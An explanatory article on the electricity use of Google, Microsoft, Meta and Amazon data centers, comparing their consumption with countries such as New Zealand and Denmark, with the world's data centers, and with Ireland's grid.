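Google says its data centers delivered over six times as much computing per unit of electricity in 2024 as they had five years earlier. Its electricity use grew about 2.5-fold over the same period, so the amount of computing must have grown roughly fifteenfold. If the amount of computing had stayed the same, the efficiency gains would have cut Google's electricity use sharply.

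Companies often use efficiency gains to do more computing. *Read Google's 10th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2025) says that quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, made training 39% faster. A given training run then takes about 28% less time. This saves electricity if Google does the same amount of training, but Google could instead use the time to train a larger model or run more experiments. Cheaper computing can also encourage more use, which economists call a rebound effect. The companies' figures don't show how much of the growth comes from this effect.

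More efficient buildings can't offset much of the growth either. Google's data centers already have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09, so eliminating all overhead, such as cooling, would save about 3.5 TWh a year. That is less than a third of the increase in their electricity use in 2025.

Efficiency gains in older services can also push the share of growth due to AI and other growing services above 100%. If Search and YouTube used 1 TWh less in a year when Google's data centers used 11.8 TWh more, AI and other growing services would have added 12.8 TWh, or 108% of the net increase. Google's statement about 2024 suggests that its older services were still adding to demand that year, but the company has not published enough to show whether they still were in 2025.

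## How do these figures compare with countries and with the world's data centers?

Google's data centers used about as much electricity in 2025 as New Zealand did. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together probably used around 175 TWh in their latest reporting years, or about half a percent of the world's electricity. Their data centers used roughly a third of the electricity consumed by data centers worldwide.

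### Countries of similar size

Using 2025 data on electricity demand by country from Ember, an energy think tank, New Project Media calculated that Google's data centers would rank 62nd in the world if they were a country, between Denmark and New Zealand. Microsoft's electricity consumption is close to Ecuador's demand in the same data. Meta's and Amazon's consumption is given below as fractions or multiples of those countries' demand.

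| Company | Electricity (TWh) | Comparison with Ember's 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Google, data centers only | 42.4 | Between Denmark (40.7) and New Zealand (43.3) |
| Google, whole company | 43.6 | Just above New Zealand |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | 37.0 | Just above Ecuador (36.6) |
| Meta, 2025 | about 25 (estimate) | Three fifths of Denmark |
| Amazon, 2025 | 63 to 74 (estimate) | 1.5 to 1.7 times New Zealand |

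The country comparisons give a fair sense of scale, but small changes in definition can change the rankings. Google's use exceeds New Zealand's if its offices are included. Microsoft's estimated use for calendar 2025, about 41 TWh, would match Denmark's instead of Ecuador's.

Grid losses have a similar effect. Ember counts demand as a country's generation plus its net imports, which includes the electricity that power lines and transformers lose on the way to customers. A company's figure excludes these losses because it is measured at the company's own meters. If New Zealand's grid loses 7% (an assumed figure), its customers received only about 40.3 TWh, less than Google's data centers used. Some national statistics count only what customers' meters record, so two reliable sources can give different totals for the same country and year.

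Google's rank of 62nd is less reliable than the direct comparisons. *Global Electricity Review 2026*, Ember's annual survey (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), covers 215 countries but has 2025 data for only 91. Those 91 account for 93% of the world's electricity, so most of the others must use little, though a few could use more than 42 TWh. If New Project Media ranked Google only against countries with 2025 data, Google's true rank may be slightly lower.

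Countries that use similar amounts of electricity can also have very different populations. Ecuador has about 18 million people and New Zealand just over 5 million, yet New Zealand uses more electricity. Comparisons with homes also depend on the country. Google's 43.6 TWh would supply about 4 million average American homes, or 16 million British homes using 2,700 kWh a year, the amount that Ofgem, the British energy regulator, treats as typical.

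Countries' totals already include the electricity that the companies used there, so adding the companies to a world total would count it twice. Denmark's 40.7 TWh, for example, includes the 0.03 TWh that Microsoft used at its own data centers in Copenhagen, and New Zealand's 43.3 TWh includes 0.02 TWh at Microsoft's Auckland site. The companies' demand is also spread across many grids. Microsoft, which used about as much electricity as Ecuador, used 56% of it in North America, 27% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 15% in Asia and 2% in Latin America.

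### Did Amazon use more energy than New Zealand?

TechRadar based its July 2026 headline on emissions, which are a poor measure of energy use. Amazon's emissions were 4% higher than New Zealand's, but its estimated electricity use was 45 to 70% higher. A reader who took the headline to be about electricity would probably reach a true conclusion, though the emissions figures can't establish it.

About half of New Zealand's emissions come from farming, much of that as methane from cattle and sheep, while most of Amazon's come from its supply chain. Amazon's renewable contracts also affect the comparison by lowering its reported footprint. Using the location-based figure for purchased electricity in its emissions assurance statement would raise the total from 80.9 million to about 99 million tonnes for the same electricity use.

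Amazon's energy use also includes far more fuel than Google's or Microsoft's, because it runs a delivery network. The fossil fuels it burned in 2025 emitted 15.0 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Diesel and jet fuel emit about 0.26 kg per kWh, so if Amazon burned mostly those, the fuel contained roughly 58 TWh. Amazon's total energy use would then be about 120 to 130 TWh, nearly twice its electricity use.

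Testing the headline would require comparing that total with all the energy New Zealand uses, including gasoline, diesel, gas and electricity. The article gives neither total.

### The four companies together

The sum for the four companies combines two published totals with two estimates. The table also lists data center consumption separately, because a comparison with the world's data centers should exclude the companies' other sites.

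| Company | Period | All electricity (TWh) | Data centers (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | 37.0 | about 36 (estimate) |
| Meta | 2025 | about 25 (estimate) | about 24 (estimate) |
| Amazon | 2025 | 63 to 74 (estimate) | about 57 (estimate) |
| Sum | | 169 to 180 | about 160 |

For Google, Microsoft and Meta, the sites outside the data-center category are mainly offices. The table is again based on the assumption that Microsoft's sites of this kind use about as much electricity as Google's. Amazon has far more of these sites. Ernst & Young lists warehouses, delivery buildings, vehicle charging, corporate offices, customer service centers and physical stores, including Whole Foods Market.

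A leak makes it possible to estimate how much of Amazon's electricity goes to data centers. SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* reports that Amazon's shared data centers used over 7.8 TWh in 2023 and provided about a fifth of its processing power. If they also used a fifth of the electricity, all of Amazon's data centers used about 39 TWh that year. They would have used 57 TWh in 2025 if their use grew by 21% a year, the rate estimated for the whole company from its emissions. That leaves 6 to 17 TWh for warehouses, shops and everything else.

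The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. The four companies' 160 TWh is 33% of that. Using calendar 2025 for Microsoft instead of its fiscal year would add about 4 TWh and raise the share to 34%. Using the companies' total electricity consumption would give 35 to 37%, but that would count Amazon's warehouses as data centers.

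Amazon is the largest source of uncertainty. *Powering AI* (Thompson, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026), a research note from the bank Barclays, estimates that Amazon's data centers used about 91 TWh in 2025. That figure would put the four companies' share at 40%. But the estimate relies on Amazon's water data, which probably overstate its electricity use. Thompson and colleagues calculate that using 91 TWh would require about 13 gigawatts of computing capacity running at 70% load, far more than the roughly 7.2 gigawatts at Amazon's self-built sites.

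The Barclays note also compares Amazon's 2025 use with the other companies' 2024 figures. On that basis, Amazon's data centers used 2.8 times as much electricity as Google. Using Google's 2025 total lowers the ratio to 2.1.

The financial firm Jefferies has ranked the top 15 data center operators by power capacity, and about two thirds of the capacity on its list belongs to the four companies, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). This share is much higher than the IEA's, but the two are compatible because the IEA's figure includes smaller operators, which the ranking leaves out.

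EnergyNow (2026), citing Ember, reports that China used 10,573 TWh of electricity in 2025, about a third of global demand, which implies a world total of roughly 32,000 TWh. The four companies use as much electricity in a year as China does in about six days. They used between 0.5 and 0.6% of the world total, and all data centers together used about 1.5%.

### Microsoft in Ireland

A company's share of electricity use can be much higher on one grid than worldwide. Microsoft's 37 TWh is about 0.12% of the world total. The data centers it owns in Dublin used 1.31 TWh in fiscal 2025, which was 4% of Ireland's metered electricity, or around 35 times Microsoft's worldwide share.

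Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes the official figures:

| Metered electricity in Ireland | 2015 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 1.24 | 7.66 | 518% |
| All other customers | 23.36 | 25.32 | 8% |
| Total | 24.60 | 32.99 | 34% |

Data centers accounted for 77% of the growth in Irish electricity consumption over those ten years. Their share rose from 5% to 23%, more than the 18% that urban households used in 2025. Meta's worldwide consumption of about 25 TWh is close to what all Irish customers other than data centers used in total in 2025.

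The CSO also publishes data-center electricity use by quarter, so its figures can be matched to Microsoft's fiscal year. From July 2024 to June 2025, Irish data centers used 1.79, 1.83, 1.82 and 1.89 TWh in successive quarters, or 7.34 TWh in all. Microsoft's own Dublin sites accounted for 18% of that. Counting any data centers Microsoft leases in Ireland would raise its share.

The official total also has gaps. The CSO's source data do not classify data centers separately, so its statisticians look for known operators by name, consult industry reports and examine the largest electricity users. They could miss a small data center inside an office building, but such omissions are unlikely to change the total much because a few large sites use far more power than many server rooms.

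In a large country, national figures can hide local demand. Microsoft's site at Boydton, Virginia, used 3.11 TWh, more than twice as much as the company's Dublin data centers. The Boydton site's use is less than 0.1% of the United States total, which exceeds 4,000 TWh a year, but it is a heavy load for the power lines and substations around a small town.

Future demand may be even more concentrated. Harder reports that the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired generating units in Louisiana, with more than 5,200 MW of capacity, to serve Meta's data centers. Running at full output all year, the units would generate about 46 TWh, more than New Zealand's electricity demand. Assuming they ran at 60% of full output, they would generate about 27 TWh, still more than Meta used worldwide in 2025.
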